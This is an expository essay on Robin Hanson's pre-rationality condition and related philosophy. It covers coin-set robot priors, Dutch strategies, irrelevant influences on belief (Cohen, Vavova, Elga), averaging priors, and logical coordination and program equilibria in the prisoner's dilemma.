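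| | Coin A lands heads | Coin A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with prior O, holding a heads ticket | +0.41 | −0.59 |
| Robot with prior P, holding a tails ticket | −0.59 | +0.41 |
| Both versions added together | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The two versions together pay 1.18 and get back 1, but only one of them exists. The bookmaker therefore collects only 0.59, and may have to pay out 1.

The bottom row also assumes that coin A lands the same way in both cases. If A lands heads when the robot has O but would have landed tails if the robot had P instead, both tickets win and the two versions gain 0.82 between them. This is possible even though the coins are independent. Independence means only that coin B's result doesn't change the probabilities for coin A, so this particular toss of A could still have come out differently.

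The bookmaker does have another kind of advantage. Someone who hasn't yet seen coin B land should expect the robot to end up with the winning ticket half the time, however coin A is bent. The robot pays 0.59, so its expected loss is 0.09. If a bookmaker dealt with a thousand such robots, each with its own coin B, he could count on a profit of about 90. But a robot that already knows it has prior O doesn't expect this loss, because it values its ticket at 0.6 and so expects to gain 0.01.

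The robot would be open to a real sure loss if it had existed before the toss. Suppose it then gave heads on coin A a probability of 0.5 and knew that coin B was irrelevant to A. The bookmaker sells it two tickets at 0.49 each. The first pays 1 if A lands tails, but is refunded if B lands tails. The second pays 1 if A lands heads, but is refunded if B lands heads. If B lands heads, the robot keeps the tails ticket, acquires prior O, and buys a heads ticket for 0.59. It has spent 1.08 and will receive 1 whichever way A lands, so it loses 0.08. If B lands tails, it keeps the heads ticket, buys a tails ticket for 0.59, and loses the same amount.

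Philosophers call this a Dutch strategy because the bookmaker trades with the agent at more than one time. It works here only because we gave the robot an earlier self that could trade. In Hanson's model, that earlier self is the pre-agent, which need never have existed and can't buy tickets.

Even when the earlier self is real, philosophers disagree about what such a loss proves. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, reports that Christensen and others argue that Dutch strategies are more like disagreements between peers than like Dutch books. A bookmaker can profit from two people who disagree by betting with each of them, and this doesn't make either of them irrational. Miller disputes the distinction, arguing that Dutch books, Dutch strategies and peer disagreements all require what computer scientists call a Byzantine failure, in which a fault writes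 an arbitrary value into a system and nothing corrects it. He therefore sees no principled reason to treat immunity to true Dutch books alone as the mark of ideal rationality. Coin B looks like such a fault, except that it acts before the robot has any correct value to lose.

Hanson can't easily use the betting argument. Four months before the first version of his paper on priors, he argued in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (Hanson 2001) that outsiders can exploit any group that doesn't behave like a single rational mind, and that few people seem to mind this about groups. The robot's two versions are at most a group of two, so the same point applies to them. His paper on priors doesn't appeal to sure losses.

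In the comments on Demski's post, a reader called zulupineapple asked how pre-rationality would help him win more bets or believe more true things, and said he wasn't interested in an idea about rationality that did neither. Demski replied that avoiding sure losses can't be the only reason for coherent beliefs, because then we could abandon rationality whenever there was nothing to bet on. He thought betting was a good way to illustrate and practise rationality, but not the same thing as rationality. He did not claim to have shown what a pre-rational agent does better.

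### Does the condition presuppose a rational creator?

Dai argued that a rational creator would have given us pre-rational priors. We don't have such priors, and he took this as a good argument that no rational creator made us. He thought that evolution made us and that it is not a rational process. Demski reads Dai as objecting to Hanson that, to be pre-rational, you must believe that the process that created you was rational, which is often implausible. Demski finds this interpretation easy to see in the mathematics, but he doesn't think Hanson meant it, and Hanson denied any close connection.

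Suppose the programmer in the robot example uses a gauge that tests how coin A is weighted, instead of tossing coin B. Before using it, she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The gauge reads high with probability 0.6 if coin A will land heads, and with probability 0.4 if it will land tails. She installs O when the gauge reads high and P when it reads low. The probability of heads given a high reading is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6, and given a low reading it is 0.4. Both of the robot's equations now hold.

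This robot has the same two possible priors as the coin-set robot and no more evidence, but it can reasonably keep its 0.6 once it learns where the number came from. The programmer didn't need to be rational, because a wire from the gauge to the robot's memory would have worked as well. Pre-rationality requires that any variation in an agent's prior carry information about the world. An unthinking process can meet this requirement, as evolution would if harsher environments made a species more pessimistic. So Hanson's denial seems correct.

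Part of Dai's worry remains. One reader blamed the programmer, since tossing coin B was a silly way to choose an opinion if she wanted it to be accurate. But blaming her doesn't tell the robot what to believe. Dai had already considered the objection, and answered that our own priors depend partly on genes, so advice not to set priors by chance comes too late for us. It would not fully help any machines we build either, because some of the randomness in evolution would reach them through us.

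*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* offers a way to reconcile Hanson and Dai. Hanson asks people to correct for the randomness they know about before regarding the remaining influences on their beliefs as rational. He does not ask them to assume that a rational process gave them their inherited attitudes. On this reading, Dai's robot has no motive to make the correction. Demski agreed with Hanson that something is wrong with such a robot, even though it violates no law of probability and may have no way to escape its situation.

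### A pre-prior that nobody holds

Demski also doubted whether a rule about pre-priors could bind anyone. A real agent acts on its prior and has no pre-prior, and Demski pointed out that nobody uses a pre-prior to make decisions. If an outsider invents a pre-prior for the robot and shows that it conflicts with the robot's prior, the robot can reasonably ask what this has to do with its own beliefs.

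One answer is that the pre-prior describes beliefs the agent already has about what might have happened. Demski thinks this is less objectionable, though it raises difficult questions about counterfactuals. The robot is certain that it has prior O, so it can't condition on having P in the ordinary way. But it can still judge how likely heads would have been if coin B had landed tails. It would say 0.6, because coin B doesn't affect coin A. It would also say that it would then have believed 0.4 and been mistaken.

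That answer isn't contradictory. People say similar things about how they would think if they were drunk. So on the counterfactual reading, the condition is about something real, but the reading alone gives no reason to obey it. Such a reason requires a further premise, such as that an agent shouldn't think itself lucky in its prior without independent grounds. Many people find this premise attractive. Demski noted that if Hanson's argument seems to us to imply something about human beings, then we are agents who find arguments about pre-priors relevant, even though we have no pre-priors. He thought the formalism had no force as it stood, but that something in it could perhaps be salvaged.

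A defender of the premise has to say where it stops applying. If chance may have set an agent's prior, it may also have set the agent's pre-prior. We could then imagine an earlier self that was uncertain which pre-prior it would get, and require the pre-prior to match that self's beliefs. The same question would arise about those beliefs, and the regress would never end.

The coin-set robot faces this regress at the first step. With prior O, it wrote a pre-prior that gave heads a probability of 0.6, and with prior P it would have written 0.4, so coin B set the pre-prior as well as the prior. This is why Hanson's repair returned O. The programmer could keep coin B from setting both by installing a pre-prior of 0.5 that the coin couldn't affect. The robot could then use this pre-prior to correct its prior, but someone could ask how the programmer chose 0.5.

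According to Demski, the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from Hanson. Justification has to end somewhere, and no belief rests on an infinite chain of unbiased steps, so seeing some bias in the process that created your prior isn't enough reason to give it up. If you have strong reasons of your own for an opinion, the fact that most other people would call it crazy is a weak objection.

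The regress does show that no agent can certify all of its beliefs as free from accident. But an agent can still correct the accidents it knows about, just as a surveyor who can't test every instrument will still stop using one she saw fall. The regress therefore doesn't excuse the robot, which knows about coin B. The robot's difficulty is that it has no other prior to use instead.

### Getting from violation to compliance

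*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Dai and Demski posted, gives the condition a more practical form. Under this version, if you learn that an irrational process created your beliefs, you should update to agree with the version of yourself that could have had different ones. In the page's example, a drunk programmer set an AI's optimism somewhere between −100 and +100 by mashing the number pad. The AI learns well enough to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its view of anything it doesn't know.

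That instruction goes further than Hanson's equation, which doesn't require an agent to update or specify what to update to. The drunk programmer's AI could move to 0, but 0 is only the middle of the programmer's scale and may not produce the most reasonable beliefs. Dai's main complaint was that the equation lacks this guidance. He admitted that standard decision theory has a similar gap, since it requires us to maximise expected utility but doesn't cover what to do if we find that we have no consistent prior and utility function. He didn't think the gap was fatal in either case, but it troubled him that researchers had put so much more work into defining rationality than into how to become rational.

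Demski described one case in which an agent does seem able to make the move. Cosmic rays occasionally strike a robot's memory and alter its probabilities, in effect giving it a new prior. The designer can't prevent this, but she can give the robot beliefs that let it repair itself when it sees evidence of a strike, if the damage is not too great. The news that a ray hit a certain memory cell corresponds to Hanson's background information about the origins of priors.

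Suppose the robot stores its probability for heads in three memory cells. If it finds 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and learns that a ray hit the third cell, it can restore 0.5, because most of its beliefs are still sound and it can infer the damaged one from them. The coin-set robot has only one cell, and coin B set its value, so the robot has no other copy to restore it from.

We can build a robot that does better by including doubts about its origin in its prior. Suppose O and P both assign probability 0.8 to the programmer having used a gauge and 0.2 to her having tossed coin B. If she used the gauge, O gives heads 0.625 and P gives it 0.375. If she tossed the coin, both give it 0.5. The overall probability of heads is then 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 under O and 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 under P, as before. But when the programmer tells this robot that she tossed coin B, it moves to 0.5 by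 ordinary updating, whichever prior it has.

This partly answers Demski's question of what a prior must be like for an agent to become pre-rational by learning about its origins. The prior should include hypotheses about where it came from, and should lean one way only under hypotheses that make the leaning informative. But both versions had to agree in advance on 0.5 for the case of the coin toss. If coin B had varied that number too, learning about the toss would have brought them no closer together. So this design helps only if some part of the prior isn't set by chance, and it can't help an agent that has already been built without such a part. Dai suggested that the two versions of such an agent might settle on 0.5 by reasoning alike.

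When Demski revived the complaint in 2018, Hanson replied in the comments that being rational in every situation is too hard a problem to solve all at once, so we should slowly collect constraints. He thought he might be adding one, and was not much persuaded by the demand for an algorithm that makes any agent fully rational from any starting point.

Demski thought this misdescribed the demand. Dai had asked about one particular robot, which was already fully rational by the usual standards. It is fair to ask whether anything could motivate that robot to become pre-rational, or at least how it should change its beliefs if it wanted to.

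Demski compared the situation to the history of game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Certain assumptions about rationality lead to this idea, but they don't pick out one equilibrium when there are several, so it's unclear how players would arrive at one. Theorists have given many answers, and Demski says they now mostly agree that Nash equilibria are generally hard to reach and correlated equilibria are much easier. He takes this as a sign that the assumptions behind Nash equilibrium were too demanding.

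Demski did not fault Hanson for lacking a full theory of how agents become pre-rational, since it would also have been unreasonable to expect John Nash to supply a full theory of how players reach equilibrium when he first proposed the concept. But if nobody can ever explain how an agent like the robot becomes pre-rational, Demski would count that as evidence that rationality doesn't require pre-rationality.

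## Is an accidental origin a reason to give up a belief?

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that are true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. So in some sense Cohen believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that is no reason to think it is sound.

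Cohen's choice of school resembles coin B because it influenced his opinion but has no bearing on whether the opinion is true. But Cohen has arguments he can re-examine and many other beliefs that don't depend on where he studied. The coin-set robot has neither. Philosophers have discussed cases like Cohen's without using pre-priors, so their debate helps show how much of the robot's problem doesn't depend on Hanson's formalism.

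Cohen found the question too puzzling to settle and set it aside. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, explains what is wrong with both quick answers. If every belief that owes something to an irrelevant factor were irrational, almost all our beliefs would be, since upbringing and schooling affect nearly everything we think. But if such factors never mattered, we could ignore the discovery that someone had brainwashed us. We need a way to tell harmless influences from harmful ones.

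### Evidence about your own reasoning

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that origins don't matter. If Cohen has no good arguments for the distinction, he should give it up wherever he studied. If he has good arguments, he still has them after learning about Harvard, and he can count himself lucky that his education led him to appreciate them.

This view draws on a real difference between what causes a belief and what supports it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a speaker who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. "Because I went to Oxford" gives a cause of Cohen's belief but no support for it.

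Vavova replies that a fact with no direct bearing on a claim can still be evidence about how well you judged it. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives a more ordinary example. A pilot does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement but leaves people feeling relaxed and sure of themselves. She should become much less confident about the fuel, even if the altitude has not affected her and her calculations are correct.

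Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, uses the pilot to interpret Cohen's case. Suppose that Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both places violate them by trusting the local experts too much. Then Cohen is like the pilot. He has evidence that he accepted arguments his own standards would reject, so he should be less sure of the distinction. (Elga suggests that if this is how graduate school works, the American Philosophical Association should issue warnings modelled on the ones in piloting magazines.)

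In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that they showed half of the participants subliminal cues that made them find the data convincing. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that saw no cues. An experimenter, however, can dismiss the thought that someone may have primed her too, because she has no evidence that anyone did.

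Suppose the cues convinced everyone who saw them, and the data alone convinced half of those who didn't. Then two thirds of the convinced participants saw the cues, so being convinced should raise your probability of having seen them from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose also that a convinced participant should be 0.9 confident in pet therapy if they saw no cues and 0.5 confident if they did. Your confidence should then be 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.63. This calculation requires a figure for what you should believe if the cues affected you, and the coin-set robot has no such figure.

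### What counts as an independent reason

Vavova's rule is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence that led you to it. Being mistaken here includes being unreliable or overconfident, as well as believing something false.

By this rule, Cohen was probably right to worry. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good at training philosophers, even after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of the two schools was teaching its students the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He could not use Harvard's rejection of the distinction as evidence that Harvard was worse.

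Cohen could have kept his belief if he'd had other grounds for ranking the schools. Suppose that students are often swayed by charismatic teachers, and that W. V. Quine, the leading critic of the distinction at Harvard, was charismatic, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. Cohen would then have had some reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to go wrong. He could have relied on this reason even if he had learned about charismatic teachers in an Oxford psychology class, as long as it didn't depend on his view of the distinction.

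A stricter rule would require you to revise any belief unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. White is suspicious of such a demand because it appears in traditional arguments for scepticism. You have no independent reason to trust all your faculties at once, since you would need some of them to assess that reason. White concludes that we must sometimes be entitled to endorse our own reasoning without independent reason to trust it.

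Vavova agrees that the stricter rule leads to scepticism, but thinks her weaker rule avoids it. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has no beliefs left to help him judge whether he is likely to be wrong. The stricter rule therefore requires him to give up all his beliefs, but Vavova's lets him keep them because he has no independent evidence of error.

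Vavova's weaker rule still seems to challenge the robot's opinion about coin A. If the robot sets that opinion aside but keeps what it knows about the programmer, it can see that coin B determined which of two incompatible opinions it got, and that coin B has no connection to coin A. That is good reason to think its opinion unreliable. But Vavova adds that you must revise only insofar as you can, and that sometimes you can't, because you don't know which way an influence has pushed you. The robot knows that O is higher than P, but not whether O is too high.

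### Can you say that you were lucky?

Elga is more permissive than Vavova. He imagines a second version of Cohen's case, in which Oxford and Harvard teach different fundamental standards and students perfectly apply the standards they were taught. In this version, Cohen hasn't violated any standard he accepts. Elga thinks Cohen may keep his belief and consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford.

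Elga admits that this sounds wrong. Cohen had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified opinion, and he has no independent reason to think he escaped. But to conclude that Cohen can't reasonably be confident, we have to assume that without an independent reason he has no good reason at all. The sceptic makes the same assumption about everything we believe. If we can reject it when arguing with the sceptic, Elga says, we can reject it here too. He thinks learning about an accident makes the general sceptical worry more noticeable but no stronger.

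Vavova thinks that a known 50% chance of error is evidence, but that the bare possibility of error is not. Elga discusses a case that seems to support her, in which you learn that a coin toss last night determined whether someone would put your brain in a vat and feed it your usual experiences. You should now be seriously unsure whether you are in a vat, although yesterday you were entitled to ignore the bare possibility.

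Elga replies that we can't always step back from our considered judgements and treat them as potentially misleading, as we always can with what we seem to see. Drivers do this with a mirror that makes cars look further away. In his example, the parents of infant twins, Jill and Jack, tossed a coin and gave Jill a treatment that made arguments for God seem more persuasive, and gave Jack one with the opposite effect. Years later the parents confess and show Jill the drugs, a video of the coin toss and an old newspaper story about it.

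Jill should accept this evidence, and she will still end up with some opinion about God. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement while believing that a coin had determined it, she could never reasonably accept the evidence, which would be absurd. Elga therefore concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to think that you were lucky.

This works only because Elga also stipulates that the treatments affect what the twins conclude even after they take the treatments into account. Otherwise Jill and Jack could both correct for the drugs and reach the same opinion regardless of the coin. So Elga's argument applies best to someone whose corrections are all determined by the same accident. The robot is in this position, because coin B would also determine any pre-prior it wrote down. Most people are not, so they can rely on the argument less.

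Some philosophers think that a belief's origin matters even without evidence of broken standards. *Etiological information and diminishing justification* (Silva, 2018) discusses a theist who learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing and becomes slightly less confident. Silva argues that information about a belief's origin can by itself reduce its justification, against the tempting view that she is blameless for losing confidence but her belief is as well justified as before.

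### Is it only disagreement?

White suspects that whatever worries us about irrelevant influences comes from something else, such as disagreement. He considers a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it admitted would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry. But the obvious reason is that capable people would be persuaded of the opposite view, and White thinks this is again a worry about disagreement.

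The robot has no actual opponent, because the version with prior P is only hypothetical, like a Harvard student who was never admitted. Possible disagreement in general can't be much of a threat to a belief, because every belief has possible opponents. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen distinguishes disagreement that is "arbitrarily absent", and Vavova agrees with him that this can be evidence of error. The robot's disagreement with its hypothetical version seems to be of this kind, since that version is missing only because of how coin B landed, which has no bearing on which opinion is better.

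Vavova thinks a belief's origin can be a reason to worry even when nobody disagrees. If we learned that a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, we should worry about it. Evolution might also have given us a belief because it helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was true. If evolution had gone differently, there might have been only slugs, which have no opinions, but that lack of disagreement wouldn't make our belief any more trustworthy.

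### One rational response or several?

So far we have assumed that at least one side must be getting something wrong, but some philosophers deny this. Uniqueness is the view that a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational response, while permissivism holds that it sometimes allows more than one.

A prior is an agent's response to having no evidence. If uniqueness covers that case too, only one prior is rational, so O and P can't both be rational, nor can the priors of two astronomers who differ about the size of the universe. Rational agents would then have a common prior, and showing this wouldn't require Hanson's argument about origins. If permissivism is true of priors, O and P might both be reasonable.

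Permissivism has some intuitive appeal. The philosopher Gideon Rosen points out that jurors may disagree about a difficult case, and scientists may disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, without any of them being irrational. One explanation is that people weigh theoretical virtues differently. If you care most about how much a theory explains and your colleague cares most about simplicity, the same data may lead the two of you to different theories.

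This suggests that if Cohen would have been rational either way, he needn't care that he could have believed the opposite. Vavova objects that he may want his belief to be true as well as rational, and the accident might be evidence that it is false. He might also have broken his own standards by reasoning in ways that don't fit with his other beliefs. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism in *Permission to Believe* (2012), makes an exception for Cohen for this reason, although she thinks that permissive cases are generally immune to worries about origins.

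Only extreme permissivism, the view that any response to the evidence is rational, would remove the worry about irrationality completely. But it would also leave us unable to criticise Riana's rival Sally, who thinks her own lottery tickets are lucky.

Moderate permissivism still leaves the robot in an odd position. Even if it grants that P is equally reasonable, it must still think that P is less accurate, and that coin B happened to give it the better prior. One measure of accuracy is squared error, which for an opinion about coin A is the square of its distance from 1 if the coin lands heads and from 0 if it lands tails. With prior O, the robot expects its own 0.6 to have a squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and P's 0.4 to have a squared error of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28.

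Epistemologists have noticed a conflict between three attractive claims: (1) some arbitrary beliefs are rational, (2) a rational agent expects its own beliefs to be more accurate than the alternatives, and (3) a rational agent doesn't consider itself lucky in what it believes. Permissivism alone doesn't resolve the conflict. Elga's conclusion about Jill amounts to rejecting the third claim, and a defender of uniqueness would reject the first.

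### Are disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, tried to avoid the question of which priors are rational by asking whether people meet the standards they apply to others. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the people involved systematically break those standards, even if no one lies.

Cowen and Hanson argue that results much like Aumann's still hold if we keep the common prior but drop most of his other assumptions. For example, the two people may have limited computing power, or they may have various biases, provided that each has a clear-headed part that can correct for them.

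They then ask which differences in priors could explain so much disagreement. Genes can't encode a detailed opinion on every subject, because people can hold independent opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But genes could encode one general belief, that you reason better than other people. Accidents, such as our mood or the way someone framed a subject, affect our first impression of it. Because this belief leads you to treat your own first impression as sound and the other person's as a mistake, it can produce endless disagreements.

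Suppose John and Mary both have such priors. John thinks that he reasons better than Mary, and that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. Cowen and Hanson object that John's forecast of who is right should depend on facts such as each person's experience, education and IQ. Once he has allowed for these, being John shouldn't change his forecast. They call this requirement indexical independence.

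The way people criticise each other suggests to Cowen and Hanson that we already accept something like it. People complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who prefers his own judgement to that of better-qualified engineers. Yet in one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that people have self-favouring priors, disapprove of such priors, and deceive themselves about having them.

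This argument is useful against Elga's position, which is that you can keep a belief of accidental origin if you haven't broken your own standards. If your confidence depends on trusting yourself more just because you are you, and you think other people shouldn't do the same, then you have broken one of your own standards. So Elga's rule would also require you to become less confident.

It doesn't apply to every difference in priors. The robot with prior O has no general belief that it reasons better than other robots, and an astronomer may favour an infinite universe without favouring herself. The complaints about judges and managers may also concern people who ignore evidence, which isn't the same as having a bad prior. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that self-confidence can be useful. Salesmen who believe in their product sell more of it, and scientists who are too optimistic about a project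 may work harder on it.

Cowen and Hanson also challenge the view that priors may differ between people but not within one person over time. If a person should keep yesterday's prior because yesterday's self produced today's, and conception counts as the same kind of link, then parents and children should share a prior too. Since all humans have common ancestors, everyone would have to share one. Most people don't accept this, so they need another reason why a person should keep the same prior from one day to the next.

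### Yudkowsky against deference

Yudkowsky's view that justification has to end somewhere resembles White's argument against the stricter rule. Under a rule that required an unbiased history for every belief, we couldn't defer to other people's opinions either, since those also have accidental causes.

But his argument doesn't refute Vavova's weaker rule, which applies only when you have particular evidence of error. The pilot can't justify trusting her fuel calculation by pointing out that everyone needs some unproved assumptions. Yudkowsky would also let your own strong reasons outweigh other people's disbelief, but if your ability to judge those reasons is in doubt, how strong they seem to you can't resolve that doubt.

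In practice the dispute is about how often we have such evidence. Learning that your genes incline you to optimism may tell you little if you have already checked your forecasts against events and corrected them. On subjects where nobody can check, as one reader of *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* pointed out, you learn only that your estimates are higher than other people's. To tell whether yours are too high, you would need to know how accurate theirs are.

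### Rolling a die for a prior

Demski takes Hanson to think that the average attitude of our species is better than an individual's own prior. A reader objected with an extreme example. Suppose that everyone at birth rolls a six-sided die for each of many claims, divides the result by 10, and uses that as the prior probability of the claim. The average prior for each claim is 0.35. If the rolls have nothing to do with the truth, their average shouldn't either, so the reader asked why 0.35 would be any better than your own roll.

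Someone replied that it would reduce the average squared error:

| | Prior | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Rolled 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Rolled 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Rolled 4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Rolled 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rolled 6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of the six | 0.35 | 0.452 | 0.152 |
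| Everyone adopts the mean | 0.35 | 0.423 | 0.123 |

If everyone switches to the mean, 0.35, the average squared error falls by about 0.029 whether the claim is true or false. This is because the average squared distance of a set of numbers from any point equals the squared distance of their mean from that point, plus their variance. Here the variance is about 0.029, and switching to the mean removes it. So averaging helps a little even when the beliefs are arbitrary.

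But 0.35 is not a good opinion. If the claim is true, everyone's estimate is far too low. The number comes from the accident of using a six-sided die and dividing by 10, and the argument doesn't correct for an error the whole group shares. Nor does it favor 0.35 in particular, since any shared number between about 0.33 and 0.39 would also do better than the individual rolls in both columns.

The result holds only if the measure of error is convex, meaning that each further step away from the truth adds at least as much error as the step before. (If every step adds the same amount, averaging makes no difference.) Yudkowsky has argued that squared error needn't be the right measure, and gave an alternative on which averaging doesn't help. The square root of the distance from the truth is another. If the claim is true, the six priors have an average square-root error of 0.799, and their mean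 has a slightly worse error of 0.806.

The person who defended averaging replied that Yudkowsky's alternative isn't convex, and that measures of error usually are convex in practice. Betting gives one reason to favour squared error. Suppose you are offered tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true, at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, and you buy whenever the price is below your probability. If your probability is 0.6 and the claim is true, you miss the 40% of tickets priced above 0.6, which would have made you 0.2 each on average. You therefore forgo 0.08 per offer, which is half your squared error of 0.16. Your loss is half your squared error for any probability, whether the claim is true or false. Square-root error gives someone who believes 0.6 a better expected score for announcing 1, so it is a poor test of honest opinions.

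Choosing which group to average over is also a problem. The reader who proposed the die noted that we could improve on the species average by leaving out toddlers, or by counting only educated people. Another participant suggested that toddlers would agree to count for less because they know how little they know. The reader answered that cranks wouldn't agree to count for less. Demski thought that Hanson mentioned the species only as a limit beyond which his argument might fail, for instance with aliens.

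Suppose educated people have an average prior of 0.2 for some claim, and the species average is 0.35. The educated average has the smaller squared error if the claim is false (0.04 against 0.12), and the species average has the smaller one if it is true (0.42 against 0.64). An educated person therefore can't use the variance argument to decide which average to adopt. They need some reason to trust one group's opinions more, such as evidence that evolution or education has pushed those opinions towards the truth on this subject.

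Even with a fixed group and an agreed measure of error, no one in the group will see switching to 0.35 as an improvement. Someone who rolled a 6 believes the claim has a 0.6 chance of being true. By that prior, keeping 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and moving to 0.35 has one of 0.6 × 0.4225 + 0.4 × 0.1225, or about 0.30. The expected error rises by the square of the distance moved, here 0.25² = 0.0625. The increase is smaller for someone who rolled a 3 or a 4, but everyone expects some increase. Averaged over the six rolls, the expected increase is 0.029, exactly as large as the reduction in error that the group is certain to get.

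Both figures are correct, because each person calculates the loss with a different probability. If the six people agreed to share their betting losses equally, they would all be willing to bet as if the probability were 0.35, since the saving to the group doesn't depend on whose prior is right. The two possible versions of the coin-set robot would also reduce their average squared error, from 0.26 to 0.25, by moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5, if coin A lands the same way for both. But each version expects the move to increase its own squared error by 0.01, and the two can't agree to share their losses because only one of them exists.

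## Reaching agreement by similar reasoning: logical coordination and symmetry

The two versions of the coin-set robot can't discuss what to believe, but each knows a lot about how the other would think. They run the same program, know the same facts about coin B, and differ in a single number. Dai suggested that this might be enough for them to agree.

This would be a case of logical coordination, in which agents make matching choices without communicating because each infers that a similar reasoner will reach the same conclusion. *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) illustrates this with arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13. When she gets 39, she can be confident that he will too.

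She has no influence on him and doesn't need to hear from him, whereas Alice needed to hear from Bob. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, his answer stays the same and only her expectation of it changes.

Logical coordination also differs from using a focal point, an option that stands out to people because of their shared culture or experience. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station. A visitor who didn't know that people meet at stations couldn't work out where to go by reasoning alone, whereas anyone who can divide will get 39.

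### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The standard test of this kind of reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Hofstadter's version, you receive these amounts in dollars:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

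Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same information. The copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, and cooperating looks better. Hofstadter extended this argument to any group of ideal reasoners. If reason alone settles what to do, they will all reach the same answer, so they only need to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so. Senci (2021) mentions earlier arguments from symmetry by Anatol Rapoport in 1960 and Lawrence Davis in 1977.

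Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty of his friends. Each friend gave him a single choice, which Hofstadter played against those of the other nineteen. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Some of the cooperators didn't use his argument either. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

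This shows that clever people facing the same problem may not reason alike, though it doesn't refute an argument about ideal reasoners. Someone who relies on logical coordination therefore needs better evidence of similarity than cleverness and a shared problem.

### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs can get better evidence, because one program can read another's text. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. A player who switched to a different program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

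The coin-set robot can't read its counterfactual version's program, but it can read its own and knows which number the programmer would have changed. Tennenholtz's comparison would fail because that number would make the two texts different. The robot needs a test that allows for differences that don't affect the decision. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with provability logic, which lets a program act on what it can prove about the other program.

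Programs that can read each other still have to coordinate on one of many possible equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In Hofstadter's dilemma, you can always get at least 1 by defecting. If the programs have you always cooperate and the other player cooperate half the time, you get 1.5 on average and the other player gets 4. This unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium, because anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1.

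### Is a correlation a reason to act?

Many philosophers reject Hofstadter's argument even for exact copies. The best-known objection comes from causal decision theory, on which an agent should consider only what its action would cause. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis imagined that you and a partner can each take $1,000 or leave it, and that each of you receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Lewis agreed that people who leave the $1,000 will probably get the million if their partners think as they do. He would still have taken the $1,000, however similar his partner was, because his choice could not affect his partner's and taking the money would leave him $1,000 better off whatever his partner did.

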